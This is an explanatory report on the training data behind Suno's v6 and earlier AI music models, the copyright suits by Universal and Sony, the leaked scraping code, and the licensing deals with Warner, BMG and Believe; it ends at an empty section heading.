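# Suno's v6 training data and the copyright exposure of its earlier music models

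## What did Suno change in September 2026?

Suno is an American company whose software turns a typed description into a complete song, with vocals, lyrics and instruments, in seconds. On 9 September 2026 it released v6, a new generation of its AI models, and announced that it would withdraw all its earlier models. Suno says it trained v6 from scratch, without starting from one of its existing models, and used different data, some of it licensed from music companies. Two of the three largest record companies, Universal Music Group and Sony Music Entertainment, are suing Suno for copying their recordings to train the earlier models. The third, Warner Music Group, also sued, then settled and became a partner.

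The release comprises three models. Paying subscribers get the flagship v6 and the more varied, less predictable v6-wild. Everyone, including free users, gets the faster v6-mini. In *Introducing v6*, Suno's co-founder and chief executive, Mikey Shulman (2026), presented the models as joint work with "our industry partners". He named Warner, the publisher and record company BMG, and Believe, which distributes music for independent artists and owns the self-release service TuneCore.

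Shulman did not discuss training data, the recordings and other material a developer uses to build a model. The public account of v6's data so far comes from Suno itself, mostly from interviews with Jack Brody, its chief product officer. In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*, Brody said the data combined material licensed from the partners with user data and included nothing from Universal or Sony. Suno added that "user data" here means preference data, or records of which of two generated songs a user liked better, and not audio that users upload. In Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models*, Brody declined to explain how the models work and said only that the new data "differs from" the old. That does not rule out overlap between the two, and he explicitly excluded only material from Universal and Sony. On launch day, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Suno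 launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that Suno had not said which catalogues it used or how much music they contributed.

The retirement of the earlier models is easier to confirm. Shulman wrote that Suno would retire them "as v6 rolls out", and Brody told Music Business Worldwide that this would happen on 9 September. Suno has since stated in its *v6 FAQ* that "all models prior to v6 have been retired", and its *Current Models* help page lists only the three new ones. Neither page is dated, so the evidence for the exact day is Brody's advance statement.

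In its *Model Availability Update (Sept 11, 2025)*, Suno announced that free users would lose access to v2 and v3, and gave better sound and faster generation as the reasons. In 2026 it withdrew every earlier model, this time for paying subscribers too. According to Constantin, this fulfilled a commitment to retire its existing models that Suno made when it settled with Warner in November 2025.

Suno "retired" its earlier models, but users keep their old songs and can still play, share, remaster and cover them. Any new version is made with v6. Suno also moved users' custom models from v5.5, the previous generation, to v6. Suno doesn't say in its announcement or help pages that it deleted the earlier models or the data used to train them. On 30 October, it told the court that it was preserving relevant data, according to *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), a summary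 by PayAuthors, a website that tracks copyright filings against AI companies.

Suno replaced its whole product line while it was growing fast. In July, *The VC betting $5.4 billion that Suno is the future of music* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that more than 100 million people had used the service since its launch less than three years earlier, that 2 million were paying for it and that it was generating 7 million tracks a day. The 100 million is a cumulative total, not a count of monthly users. Axios's *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* reported that annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions over a full year, had passed $300 million by February 2026. On 3 June, *The Next Chapter for Suno* (Shulman, 2026) announced that investors had put in more than $400 million at a valuation of $5.4 billion. That valuation, which includes the new money, was more than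 double the one from seven months before.

### How a music model is made

Suno has published little about the design of its models, but Shulman described the basic approach in *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. The company gave its model no notes, scales or other music theory and had it work directly on the sound wave, measured 48,000 times a second. At that rate, a three-minute song is a string of about 8.6 million numbers for each audio channel. The rest of the process follows the usual outline for generative audio models, and only some of its steps involve copying existing recordings.

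1. Collecting audio. The developer receives files from a rights holder or downloads them. Every file that it saves is a copy of a recording. Suno admits that it obtained audio for its training data from YouTube with yt-dlp, a free program that saves streamed audio as a file.

2. Processing. Engineers convert the files to one format, throw out duplicates and damaged files, cut songs into shorter pieces and attach text such as genre, mood and lyrics, so that the model can learn which words go with which sounds. Many developers also compress the wave into a much shorter sequence of codes. This work produces further copies, some whole and some partial.

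3. Training. A model consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine what it generates. In a model trained from scratch they start out as more or less random values. The training program loads pieces of music into memory, has the model predict a part that it cannot see (or remove noise that the program has added), measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The copies in memory are brief, but the program may load the same song again and again. What remains at the end is a file of weights and not a library of songs, although models sometimes memorise passages, and lawyers disagree about whether weights that can reproduce a song count as a copy of it.

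4. Tuning on preferences. Suno generates two versions of a song at each request and takes signals about which one the user prefers. A developer can use such records to adjust the weights again, so that the model produces more of what people like. This step requires no new copies of outside recordings, because its raw material is songs that the company's own models made.

5. Generating. A user types a request and the model computes new audio from its weights. It does not look anything up in the training data. A copying problem arises here only if the result reproduces a recognisable part of an existing work.

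The record companies' main claims concern the copies Suno made of their recordings during collecting, processing and training. Another claim concerns collecting alone. Section 1201(a) of the US copyright statute forbids people to bypass a technical measure that controls access to a work. According to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), the companies allege that Suno did this by getting around YouTube's "rolling cipher", which obscures the addresses of the audio files. A developer can therefore face liability for a model before anyone has generated a song with it.

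### Two copyrights in one song

A commercially released song normally carries two copyrights, one in the musical composition and one in the sound recording. The composition is the melody, harmony and lyrics, and songwriters and their publishers usually hold the rights to it. The sound recording is one particular recorded performance, and a record label usually holds the rights to it. A band that covers a song makes a new sound recording of the same composition. A company that copies an audio file for training copies both the composition and the recording, so it may need permission from two sets of owners, or a legal defence against each.

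The suits by Universal and Sony concern sound recordings. Akin Gump's *Copyright Allegations Levied Against Music Generators* (2024), a law firm's note on the first of these suits, contrasts it with an earlier case against the AI company Anthropic over lyrics. In US law, the owner of a sound recording cannot stop someone else from independently recording a close imitation, but the owner of a composition can object when a new recording uses the same melody or words. Labels therefore have a firmer basis for a claim in the copies used to train a model than in songs that merely sound similar.

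Suno's principal defence is fair use, a US rule that permits some copying without a licence. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Suno's output is relevant to the fourth factor because the labels argue that a flood of AI songs dilutes the market for their recordings. If the defence fails, the labels can ask for statutory damages, which a court sets within a range for each infringed work without requiring proof of actual loss. The maximum is $150,000 per work, as Complete Music Update (2026) noted when Universal and Sony tried to add recordings to their list, so the amount Suno could owe depends heavily on the number of works in the case.

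### From the first lawsuit to the second

The main dates in the dispute with the record companies are these:

- 24 June 2024: Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in the federal court in Massachusetts, and its rival Udio in New York. The complaint against Suno listed 560 recordings, which the labels later described as a mere illustration.
- 25 November 2025: Warner and Suno announced a settlement and a partnership, a date that Law360's *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Uncharted Labs, Inc. et al* records. Suno said that it would launch licensed models in 2026. Warner's companies left the case in January, as Music Business Worldwide reported, and Universal and Sony carried on.
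- 18 August 2026: Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV refused to let Universal and Sony add 61,026 works to the case and suggested that they bring a separate, related one.
- 25 August 2026: The two companies amended their original complaint to add the claim about YouTube's technical protection. Suno filed its answer on 1 September, with the admission about yt-dlp.
- 9 September 2026: Suno released v6.
- 18 September 2026: Universal and Sony brought the second case, over 60,202 further recordings, in the same court. It went to the same judge.
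- 30 October 2026: Suno asked the court to pause the second case until it had decided the question of fair use in the first. On the same day Judge Saylor moved the deadline for motions that could settle the first case without a trial to 22 June 2027.

On that schedule, the court is unlikely to rule on fair use before the second half of 2027. By then Suno will have been running on v6 for most of a year, while the case concerns how it built earlier models that are no longer available.

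### Three questions to keep apart

Whether Suno made v6 without unlicensed copies of other people's music depends on what the licences cover, what else went into the training data and whether v6 took anything from its predecessors. Brody's account leaves the last question partly open, since Axios reported from its interview with him that Suno had carried over "technical and preference learnings" from the earlier models. Universal and Sony argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to Campbell (2026), in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. No court has ruled on that allegation.

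Whether Suno's earlier models were lawful depends on the copies Suno already made to train them. Suno calls that training "quintessential fair use" in a filing that Complete Music Update (2026) quoted on the day of the v6 launch, and the labels dispute the claim. The American court, in Massachusetts, has not yet ruled. On 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled against Suno in a case brought by GEMA, a German collecting society for songwriters and publishers. MusicRadar, in *Suno has rebuilt its AI music models from scratch with licensed music*, reported that the court found Suno had infringed copyright by training without permission. The German decision does not bind the Massachusetts court, which has to apply the American fair use test.

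A licence to train v6 does not by itself excuse the copies Suno had already made to train its earlier models, but the change could indirectly help or hurt Suno in court. Suno can tell a court that it has stopped offering the disputed models, which may bear on whether the court needs to order it to stop. The labels can reply that Suno's deals with Warner, BMG and Believe prove that licences were available, and that its unlicensed copying deprived them of licensing income.

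## What were Suno's earlier models trained on?

Suno has admitted in court that it trained its earlier models on tens of millions of recordings gathered from the internet, including at least some from YouTube. Universal and Sony have since searched the training data and reported finding millions of their recordings in it. The evidence for other sources, such as the streaming service Deezer and the stock library Pond5, is weaker because it comes from code that a hacker stole and passed to journalists.

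### Admissions: Suno's answers in court

Before the labels sued, Suno disclosed very little about its training data. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the company told Bloomberg News its software was trained on publicly available data from the internet, but declined to be more precise. In April 2024 the labels asked for a complete list of the training material, and Suno refused.

Suno (2024) first made an admission about its training data on 1 August 2024, in its answer to the original complaint. In an answer, a defendant admits or denies each allegation, and a court normally treats the admissions as settled for that case. Suno wrote that the "tens of millions of recordings" behind its model "presumably included" some that the plaintiffs own. It described its training data as "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, together with text descriptions, and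 said that it had respected paywalls and password protections. Haring (2024), in *AI Startup Suno Claims "Fair Use" Copyright Doctrine Allows Training*, quoted a blog post from the same day in which Shulman said of the copyrighted music online that "some of it is owned by major record labels". Moreno (2025), in *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges To AI Music Suits*, reported that the labels' trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America, called the answer "a major concession of facts they spent months trying to hide".

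But the concession was limited. Suno did not admit to copying any particular song or name any websites. It made the concession in the summer of 2024, when its newest model was v3.5.

In September 2025, the International Confederation of Music Publishers gave the magazine Billboard datasets that, according to the labels, showed Suno taking recordings from YouTube. The same month, the labels asked to add a stream-ripping claim to their lawsuit (Music Business Worldwide, *Inspired by Anthropic's $1.5B book piracy payout, record labels accuse Suno*, 2025). The judge allowed the claim in August 2026, and Suno then had to respond to it.

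Suno (2026) admitted on 1 September that it had used yt-dlp to get training audio from YouTube. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2026), UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment had alleged that Suno used both yt-dlp and a similar tool, YT-DL. They cited Suno's written replies to their questions, so Suno had evidently told them about its methods before it disclosed them publicly. Music Business Worldwide pointed out in *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* that Suno's answer named only yt-dlp.

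Suno did not say how much audio it took from YouTube. The labels allege that "many (if not all)" of the copyrighted recordings in the training data came from there, which Suno denied, along with breaking the law. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* reports that Suno's lawyers had argued earlier that YouTube videos are freely accessible to anyone. On that view, downloading from YouTube is consistent with Suno's 2024 statement that it had respected paywalls. The labels reply that YouTube's rolling cipher is meant to stop people from saving what they stream.

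On 20 October Suno repeated the admission in its answer to the complaint in the second case. According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno admitted to training on "millions" of sound recordings and to using yt-dlp on YouTube, but said it did not know whether the labels owned the 60,202 recordings on their list.

### Discovery: matching the labels' recordings

Suno's admissions did not identify which of the labels' recordings it had copied. The labels found out through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other access to relevant evidence. UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment describe the process in their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Leave to Amend* (2026). Suno made its training data available in a secure room at its lawyers' office, and the labels first inspected it on 15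 April 2025. There were millions of files, too many to check by ear, so the labels proposed using Audible Magic, a commercial service that identifies recordings by their audio fingerprints.

An audio fingerprint is a compact code that software computes from the sound itself, typically by detecting which frequencies stand out at which moments. Two copies of the same recording produce nearly the same fingerprint, even if one is a studio file and the other comes from a YouTube video. A cover by another band normally produces a different one, because the voices, instruments and timing differ. Labels regularly send Audible Magic their recordings with titles and artists' names, and the company keeps a database to compare new files against. A match therefore points to a particular sound recording, not just to a song.

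The two sides took months to agree on how to do this. Suno worried about security and about competitors learning what was in its data. From 3 November 2025, the labels' experts spent two weeks in the secure room computing fingerprints of Suno's audio files. They then sent the fingerprints to Audible Magic, which completed the comparison on 2 January 2026. Each match came with the artist, the title, the recording's standard identification code (ISRC) and the name of the company that had supplied it to Audible Magic. The experts removed other companies' details before giving the labels the results, so the list does not show how much of the data came from Warner or from independent labels.

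The labels reported that the fingerprints matched "millions" of recordings that Universal and Sony companies had supplied. They chose 61,026 of these for the lawsuit, or at most about 3%, assuming "millions" means at least two million.

In their memorandum, the labels attribute the small share to the work of documenting ownership, since a label has to show that it holds the rights to each recording in its claim. For recordings made since 1972, Sony's staff gathered copyright registration certificates, looked up the ISRC codes of the recordings they covered and compared those codes by hand with the match results. They then removed recordings for which Sony's US rights had clearly expired. Universal started with works it had already asserted in other lawsuits and older recordings it had listed with the Copyright Office. It also picked out artists whose complete discographies it could include,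 and checked with artists' representatives. The labels said they could have gone through the full results but stopped at a "representative subset" to avoid further delay. They filed the second case after the judge refused to add the works to the first. The 60,202 recordings in that case therefore reflect how much the labels had documented rather than how much Suno copied.

No court has yet tested the matching, and the public account of it comes from the labels and their experts. On 4 June, Suno (2026) opposed the request to add the works. It said it had "never denied" training on tens of millions of recordings, including works the labels might own. But it argued that a match shows only that a Universal or Sony company submitted the recording to Audible Magic, and that to prove ownership the labels would have to produce contracts, many of them decades old, with thousands of artists. This argument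 could greatly affect the number of works for which Suno might have to pay, but it concerns who owns the recordings and does little to dispute the evidence that Suno had them. Suno would also find it awkward to attack Audible Magic's technology, since it uses that technology to check the audio its users upload.

### Leak: the code that 404 Media saw

The most detailed list of training sources comes from a hacker. Have I Been Pwned's *Suno* (2026), an entry in a public database of data breaches, dates the break-in to November 2025 and says it became known the following July. The hacker obtained customer data, including more than 55 million email addresses, and Suno's source code, some of which went to the technology news site 404 Media.

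In 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*, the site reported that the code appeared to date from 2023 and 2024. It contained instructions for scraping, or collecting files from websites automatically, and comments in which programmers had noted the size of various datasets:

| Name in the code | Apparent source | Hours of audio |
|---|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | YouTube Music | 152,162 |
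| youtube_music | YouTube Music | 113,879 |
| pond5_music | Pond5, a stock library | 62,117 |
| imslp | International Music Score Library Project, mainly classical music | 19,514 |
| genius_hq | Genius, a lyrics site | 17,615 |
| deezer | Deezer, a streaming service | 12,287 |
| jamendo | Jamendo, a library of independent music | 3,726 |
| free sound | Freesound, a library of sound clips | 410 |
| musescore_lyrics | MuseScore, a sheet music site | 103 |

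Together these datasets come to about 382,000 hours, or almost 44 years of continuous sound. The two YouTube datasets make up roughly 70% of the total.

Another file lists 2,013,545 clips in the YouTube Music collection. If that is the same collection as the 113,879 hours in the table, the average clip lasts about 3.4 minutes, which suggests whole songs rather than excerpts. If clips in all nine datasets averaged that length, there would be just under 7 million in total. Suno has admitted to using "tens of millions" of recordings, so the table is probably incomplete, unless Suno counts recordings differently.

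Music Business Worldwide's *Suno scraped YouTube, Deezer to train AI, hacked code reveals* gives further details from the 404 Media report. Suno's code searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs, apparently to get vocals without instruments. It downloaded from YouTube through Bright Data's proxies, which are intermediary servers that hide where a request comes from. Suno also compiled a list of about 420,000 podcasts and tried to download about a million hours of them.

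The scraping code shows what Suno's engineers set out to collect, but they may have discarded a lot of it before training. The podcasts, for example, may never have reached a music model. An attempt to download a million hours of them may have failed or stopped early, and a comment elsewhere in the code reads "non-music will be filtered out". The labels themselves allege that only "a portion" of what Suno copied became training data. The code also dates from 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't show what Suno added later.

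404 Media could not tell exactly how Suno had taken material from platforms other than YouTube, including Deezer and Pond5, which sell access to music. Suno told the court in 2024 that it had respected paywalls, but the leak doesn't settle whether it did.

ArtistDirect's *Suno Hack Exposes Massive Scraping of YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* (2026) reports that a Suno spokesperson described the code as "outdated and no longer used by the company" and repeated that Suno had trained its models on publicly available music files and metadata. Suno did not call the code a fake. Its later admission about yt-dlp supports the leak's account of YouTube, but there is no comparable confirmation for Deezer, Genius or the stock libraries. The music publisher Reservoir included the detail about Bright Data among its allegations when it sued Suno on 21 October, according to PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues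 Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026).

### Inference: the output tests of 2024

When the labels first sued, they had no access to the training data and had to work out its contents from the songs Suno generated. They wrote prompts that described a famous recording by its decade, genre and type of singer, and usually included the original lyrics. If the result closely resembled the recording, they inferred that Suno had trained on it. They identified the 560 recordings in the first case this way.

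The labels' best-known example is Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", a recording that Universal owns. They gave Suno the song's lyrics and asked for 1950s rock and roll with an "energetic male vocalist". One of the results had the distinctive rhythm of Berry's chorus and the same melodic shape on the words "go Johnny, go, go". The labels counted 29 such outputs and printed some of them in musical notation next to the original. They argued that the similarities "are only possible because Suno copied" the recordings that contain these features.

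In its 2024 answer, Suno said that Spotify has hundreds of recordings of "Johnny B. Goode" and that its model could have picked up the rhythm and melody from any of them. Those features belong largely to the musical composition, which the labels do not own. Suno named two publishers as the composition's apparent owners, including BMG, which is now a partner in v6. Suno also played down the question of whether Berry's recording was in the data, writing that the case was "not a 'whodunnit'" because the data probably contained many Universal recordings either way.

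Suno was right that a melody can't show which recording it came from, though the test is decent evidence that the model had learned the song from somewhere. The same problem affects the labels' evidence for "Rock Around the Clock" and "Great Balls of Fire". They produced ten outputs for each song and again pointed mainly to the tune. Their examples of outputs that sounded like particular singers, such as the members of ABBA, are harder to explain by cover versions, though the data could also have included a good imitator.

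Some of the prompts were more direct than the one for "Johnny B. Goode". The labels typed "bill haley comets" in one and "jerry lee lewis" in another, although Suno told the court in 2024 that it had designed the tool to reject requests that named an artist.

The fingerprint results have largely replaced these tests as evidence, because fingerprinting compares the training files with the labels' recordings. The labels kept the examples in their amended complaint of August 2026, and Suno again denied that a resemblance proves what the model was trained on.

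### What is still unknown

The exact size of the training data is secret. The labels know it but redacted it from the public copies of their filings, along with the number of recordings they matched. In June 2026 they asked the court to let them publish both numbers, as Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony urge court to reject Suno's bid* reported. Suno objected that competitors could use the total to benchmark and copy its systems. The labels answered that a "slightly more precise count" could hardly hurt a company that had already admitted the total was in the tens of millions. Later that month Suno again asked for secrecy, according to *Suno seeks impoundment of total number of audio files* (2026), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

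Suno has also not said publicly which sources it used for which model. In its court filings it mostly refers to "its model", in the singular. In its answer of 1 September 2026, Suno confirms that v3, v3.5 and v4 were all released in 2024, but does not link any data to them. The leaked code stops at about the same time. There is no public breakdown of the training data for v5.5, the model that v6 replaced. Suno may have reused its old collection, added to it or replaced parts of it. It is also unclear whether Suno kept downloading from YouTube after the labels sued in June 2024. If it did, it would be harder for Suno to argue, as it does in its answer, that any infringement was innocent.

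## What is in the v6 training data, and on what terms was it licensed?

When Suno released v6, most or all of the licensed music in its training data came from Warner. Suno was still adding music from BMG and from artists who release through Believe and TuneCore. It also used "user data", which it says means preference data. According to Jack Brody, it used nothing from Universal or Sony. The public cannot check any of this, because Suno has published no track list or total and has announced no outside audit.

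The licence contracts are private too. In their press releases, Warner, BMG and Believe promised payment and some choice for artists, but gave no percentages and quoted no contract terms. BMG's licence covers both recordings and compositions. Warner's covers recordings, but it is unclear whether it also covers compositions. A recording licence alone does not permit anyone to copy the underlying composition.

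### Whose music was in v6 at launch

Brody told Music Business Worldwide that the partners manage the licensed data themselves and that Warner had "basically figured out which music to hand over". Warner could have supplied most of its catalogue or a small part of it. Neither Warner nor Suno has explained how Warner chose, for example whether it left out music by artists who objected. Even a narrow selection could be substantial, since Warner Music Group (2025) listed Atlantic, Elektra, Parlophone and Reprise among its labels when it announced the deal.

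BMG announced its licensing deal with Suno only four weeks before v6 launched. On launch day, Suno told Music Business Worldwide that BMG's music had "begun being added" to the model, which could mean a first batch or most of the catalogue. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with BMG* reports that BMG represents more than 3 million songs and recordings, including works by Tina Turner and Paul Simon.

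Believe (2026) announced its deal on 8 September, the day before v6 launched, and wrote that music from participating artists and labels "will be included" in the new models. Shulman (2026), in *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore*, also wrote about this as a future step and described Believe's artists as part of "what comes next". Because preparing audio and training on it takes time, v6 probably contained little or none of Believe's music at launch, unless Believe delivered it well before the announcement.

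To add music from BMG or Believe to a finished model, Suno has to do more training, either by adjusting v6's weights or by building a new version. It has not said which it is doing. If it updates the weights and keeps the name, its launch-day statements may no longer describe the current v6.

Press accounts of the launch differ on which partners' music was already in v6's training data, and on whether Suno used anything besides licensed data. The table below compares five accounts. The Verge's is taken from AInauten's *Suno releases its first AI music model made with record industry help*, a short summary on an AI news site. Schwarzkopp's *Suno launcht neues Modell mit lizenzierten Daten* (2026) appeared in MusikWoche, a German trade magazine.

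| Account | Licensed music in v6 | User data |
|---|---|---|
| Music Business Worldwide | From "these partners", with BMG's and Believe's still arriving | Yes, meaning preference data |
| Axios | From Warner, with BMG's and Believe's still arriving | Yes, not defined |
| Engadget | From "our partners" | Yes, not defined |
| The Verge, via AInauten | From Warner, BMG and Believe | Yes, not defined |
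| MusikWoche (Schwarzkopp) | From Warner only, so far | None, only licensed data |

The most specific accounts agree about Warner. Axios got its description from Brody, and Schwarzkopp relied on Shulman's Billboard interview. Engadget and The Verge mention several partners, but they are probably describing the whole v6 project more loosely. MusicRadar reported that the data included recordings from both Warner and BMG, which is possible if Suno had trained on a first batch from BMG by then.

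Only Schwarzkopp reports that v6 used licensed data exclusively. According to the article, Shulman stressed this several times in his blog post and in the Billboard interview, and called the material "Partner Data". But the blog post does not mention training data, and Brody told the other four outlets that Suno had also used user data. The article also misdates the launch to November. Still, the two executives may not have contradicted each other if Shulman was talking only about music, which would exclude preference data such as records of which songs users liked.

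Brody called the data a combination of licensed material and user data, but he did not say it contained nothing else, and he ruled out only Universal and Sony by name. That leaves open whether Suno used recordings by independent labels and self-released artists who have no deal with it. It would help to know exactly what Shulman told Billboard, because a clear statement that all the music came from partners would rule out those recordings too. AInauten's summary likewise calls it "unclear" whether the v6 data is free of "dubiously obtained content".

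Brody told The Verge that the new set "does not include the same data that our previous models were trained on", a stronger claim about the old data than he made elsewhere. This can hardly be true of the songs themselves, because Suno told the court in 2024 that it had trained on essentially all music files of reasonable quality on the open internet, which must have included many songs that Warner later licensed. Brody more likely meant that Suno did not reuse its old files and trained on new copies from its partners.

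The licensed collection is probably smaller than the old one. BMG's entire catalogue would be a modest addition to a collection of tens of millions of recordings, and Suno had only started on it. Music Business Worldwide asked Brody how v6 could be Suno's best model without Universal's and Sony's recordings. He said much of the improvement came from research, model design and tuning the models on preferences. That is plausible, but Suno gathered many of those preferences from users of its earlier models.

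### What Suno means by "user data"

Only Music Business Worldwide reported that Suno uses this phrase to mean preference data, not uploaded audio. The difference matters because v6 lets people upload audio as a starting point for a song, and that audio may be a voice memo or a commercial track they do not own. Shulman wrote that Suno screens uploaded audio and lyrics for unauthorised use, but no screening catches everything.

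Suno's terms of service would allow it to use much more than preferences. The version in effect since 3 September 2026 gives Suno a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence to users' "Content", which Music Business Worldwide found to include both what users submit and what Suno generates for them. Suno may use all of it to improve its AI models. Submissions evidently include audio, since an excerpt of the terms archived by ConductAtlas refers to submissions from which Suno builds a user's "Voice Model".

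Suno does this "without compensation to you", according to another excerpt from the terms on ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' legal documents. Paying subscribers receive Suno's rights in the songs they generate, under a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service* (2026). But the licence back to Suno also covers generated songs, so a subscriber can own a song and still have no say over whether Suno trains on it. ConductAtlas last retrieved the terms on 21 October and had detected no change since September.

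The terms set out what Suno is allowed to do, which may be more than it does. Its privacy policy is closer to a description of practice. In the version dated 23 June 2026, which ConductAtlas (2026) also archived, Suno wrote that it uses "certain User Activity Information, Submissions, Interactive Chat Information, and other Content" to train and enhance its models. This could be consistent with what Suno said about v6, because submissions also include typed prompts and lyrics, and the policy applies to all the models behind the service. Suno could therefore train some of its models on submissions and still keep uploaded audio out of v6, though the public has only Suno's word that it kept the audio out.

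Users also confirm in the terms that Suno needs no further permission from anyone to train on their submissions. That confirmation does not bind a label that never agreed to the terms. If a user uploaded a Universal recording and Suno trained on it, Suno might have a claim against the user but would have no licence from Universal.

Suno's definition excludes uploads but does not address the audio of songs that Suno's earlier models generated. The terms allow Suno to train on those songs too, and users produced the preference data by comparing pairs of them.

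### The three deals

| | Warner | BMG | Believe and TuneCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 25 November 2025 | 12 August 2026 | 8 September 2026 |
| Rights covered | Recordings; unclear for compositions | Recordings and compositions | "Participating repertoire"; type of right not stated |
| Artists' consent | Opt-in for names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions in new AI songs | Artists and songwriters can "choose to participate" | Only participating artists and labels |
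| Payment | Share of Suno's revenue, reportedly also equity | Share of Suno's revenue | Share of Suno's revenue |
| Past use | Warner's lawsuit settled | Past use of recordings and compositions settled | Not mentioned |

The entries on revenue come from Brody, who told Music Business Worldwide that Suno would share "a portion of our revenue" with its partners from launch day. He did not give separate terms for each company.

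BMG was the clearest about which rights it licensed. It described a framework for its "recorded and music publishing repertoire" (publishing here means compositions). In August, BMG expected to complete a merger with Concord, another owner of recordings and compositions, by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether the Suno licence will extend to Concord's catalogue.

Warner's press release is vaguer, with a commitment to "licensed models" but no statement of which copyrights Warner licensed to Suno. Warner could have included compositions, since it owns Warner Chappell Music, a publisher with more than a million copyrights. By contrast, when Warner settled with Suno's rival Udio six days earlier, the companies specified that the deal covered both recorded music and publishing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025).

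There is some evidence that compositions are part of the Suno deal anyway. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff in September that songwriters as well as artists would share in the money from Suno, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). It would be odd to pay songwriters if Suno had licensed nothing from them. But Kyncl may have meant revenue from later products, in which users will remix songs by artists who agree to it, rather than from v6's training.

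### Why a licence for a recording may not cover the song

The owner of a recording can license only the rights it holds. For example, Universal owns Chuck Berry's recording of "Johnny B. Goode", a song the labels used in their tests of Suno's earlier models, but the composition apparently belongs to BMG and another publisher. If Universal licensed the recording to Suno, Suno would still need the publishers' permission, or a legal defence, to copy the song's melody and lyrics.

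The BMG deal, by contrast, may give Suno permission to use BMG's interest in the composition, if whoever represents Berry's songs has chosen to take part, but it gives Suno no right to Berry's recording. Suno could train on a different recording of the song, but only with permission from that recording's owner and probably from the second publisher, since publishers usually license only their own shares.

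Record labels already have permission to put other people's songs on their records, usually through a mechanical licence, but that doesn't necessarily allow Suno to train on those songs. The standard licence in the US copyright statute covers copies made mainly to distribute to the public for private use, and a copy on a training server is hard to fit into that description. A privately negotiated licence could be broader, but Suno would have to check its wording.

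Warner's catalogue raises this problem on a large scale. Where Warner Chappell controls a whole composition, Warner can license both copyrights. But a pop song often has several writers with different publishers, and artists record covers of songs from other companies' catalogues. So some recordings on Warner's labels must contain songs that Universal's or Sony's publishing businesses own wholly or partly. Brody's assurance that v6 "doesn't include data from Universal or Sony" most naturally refers to their recordings. He did not say whether Warner had also removed its own recordings of their songs. Unless Warner removed those recordings, or somebody cleared the compositions separately, Suno trained v6 on songs that it had no licence to copy.

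The same applies to TuneCore, whose customers include many people who release covers. An artist who covers someone else's song can license the recording to Suno, but not the song itself.

Axios reported that Suno agreed in the Warner settlement to build its new model on "fully-licensed material". Suno could have licensed every recording in v6's training data and still not have met that standard if some of the compositions were unlicensed.

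### How much choice artists had

Warner's Kyncl promised that new AI songs would use an artist's or songwriter's name, image, likeness, voice or compositions only if that person opted in. That list does not include sound recordings, and the promise covers the songs Suno generates, not the training. Together with Brody's remark that Warner chose the music, this suggests that Warner could supply recordings for training without asking each artist. Warner has not said whether it asked anyway or left out artists who were likely to object.

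BMG said that artists and songwriters "who choose to participate" would have their rights protected and be compensated. It did not specify whether participating means letting Suno train on their music, taking part in later products, or both. It also did not explain what happens to the music of people who decline.

Under Believe's deal, Suno trains its models on music from participating artists and labels, who can separately opt in to new products. MusicRadar also understood the deal as letting Believe and TuneCore artists choose whether Suno trained on their music. This is the clearest consent arrangement of the three, though a label can presumably choose for its artists.

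In June, Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reported that the American Federation of Musicians, a union, had sued the two record companies over deals of this kind. The union alleges that the companies licensed its members' work for AI training without their consent and did not share the settlement money with them. If the union wins, the ruling would immediately affect the record companies, not Suno. But the case shows that a label's permission does not necessarily include the musicians' permission.

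### How the money reaches artists

Suno pays the companies, and Brody said that these rightsholders "are responsible for figuring out how to distribute that capital". He declined to give Axios any financial terms. MusicRadar noted that neither Warner nor BMG had disclosed how much individual artists would receive or how the distribution would work.

Kyncl wrote in his note to staff that Warner's artists and songwriters would share in revenue from Suno's paying subscribers, though the note, as reported, gives no rate or payment date. Suno already has these subscribers, so the income does not depend on a future product. Constantin reported that labels would earn money from launch day but artists only once Suno released its planned products for remixing their work. That looks too pessimistic, at least for Warner's artists.

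Suno's annual recurring revenue is more than $300 million, so each percentage point shared with the partners would be worth at least $3 million a year to them together. Dividing the money fairly will be difficult because a music model does not normally record which training songs influenced a particular result, whereas a streaming service can count how often people play each track. Warner will need some other rule, such as paying for each track it supplied or dividing the money according to artists' shares of ordinary streaming.

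Warner may also have taken equity in Suno as part of the settlement. Music Business Worldwide's *Robert Kyncl justifies Suno deal* reported this without naming a source, and Warner's press release does not mention it. If the report is right, Warner has gained as Suno's valuation has since risen from $2.45 billion to $5.4 billion. Warner has not said whether artists would share in that gain.

Kyncl has defended the deal mainly on commercial grounds. He argued on a podcast in August that if the labels shut Suno down, users would move to another service, perhaps an unlicensed open-source model that the labels could not reach. He thought it better to license a popular company that was willing to change. This argument is reasonable, but it would justify a wide range of terms, including ones that are poor for artists.

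### Which past claims the deals ended

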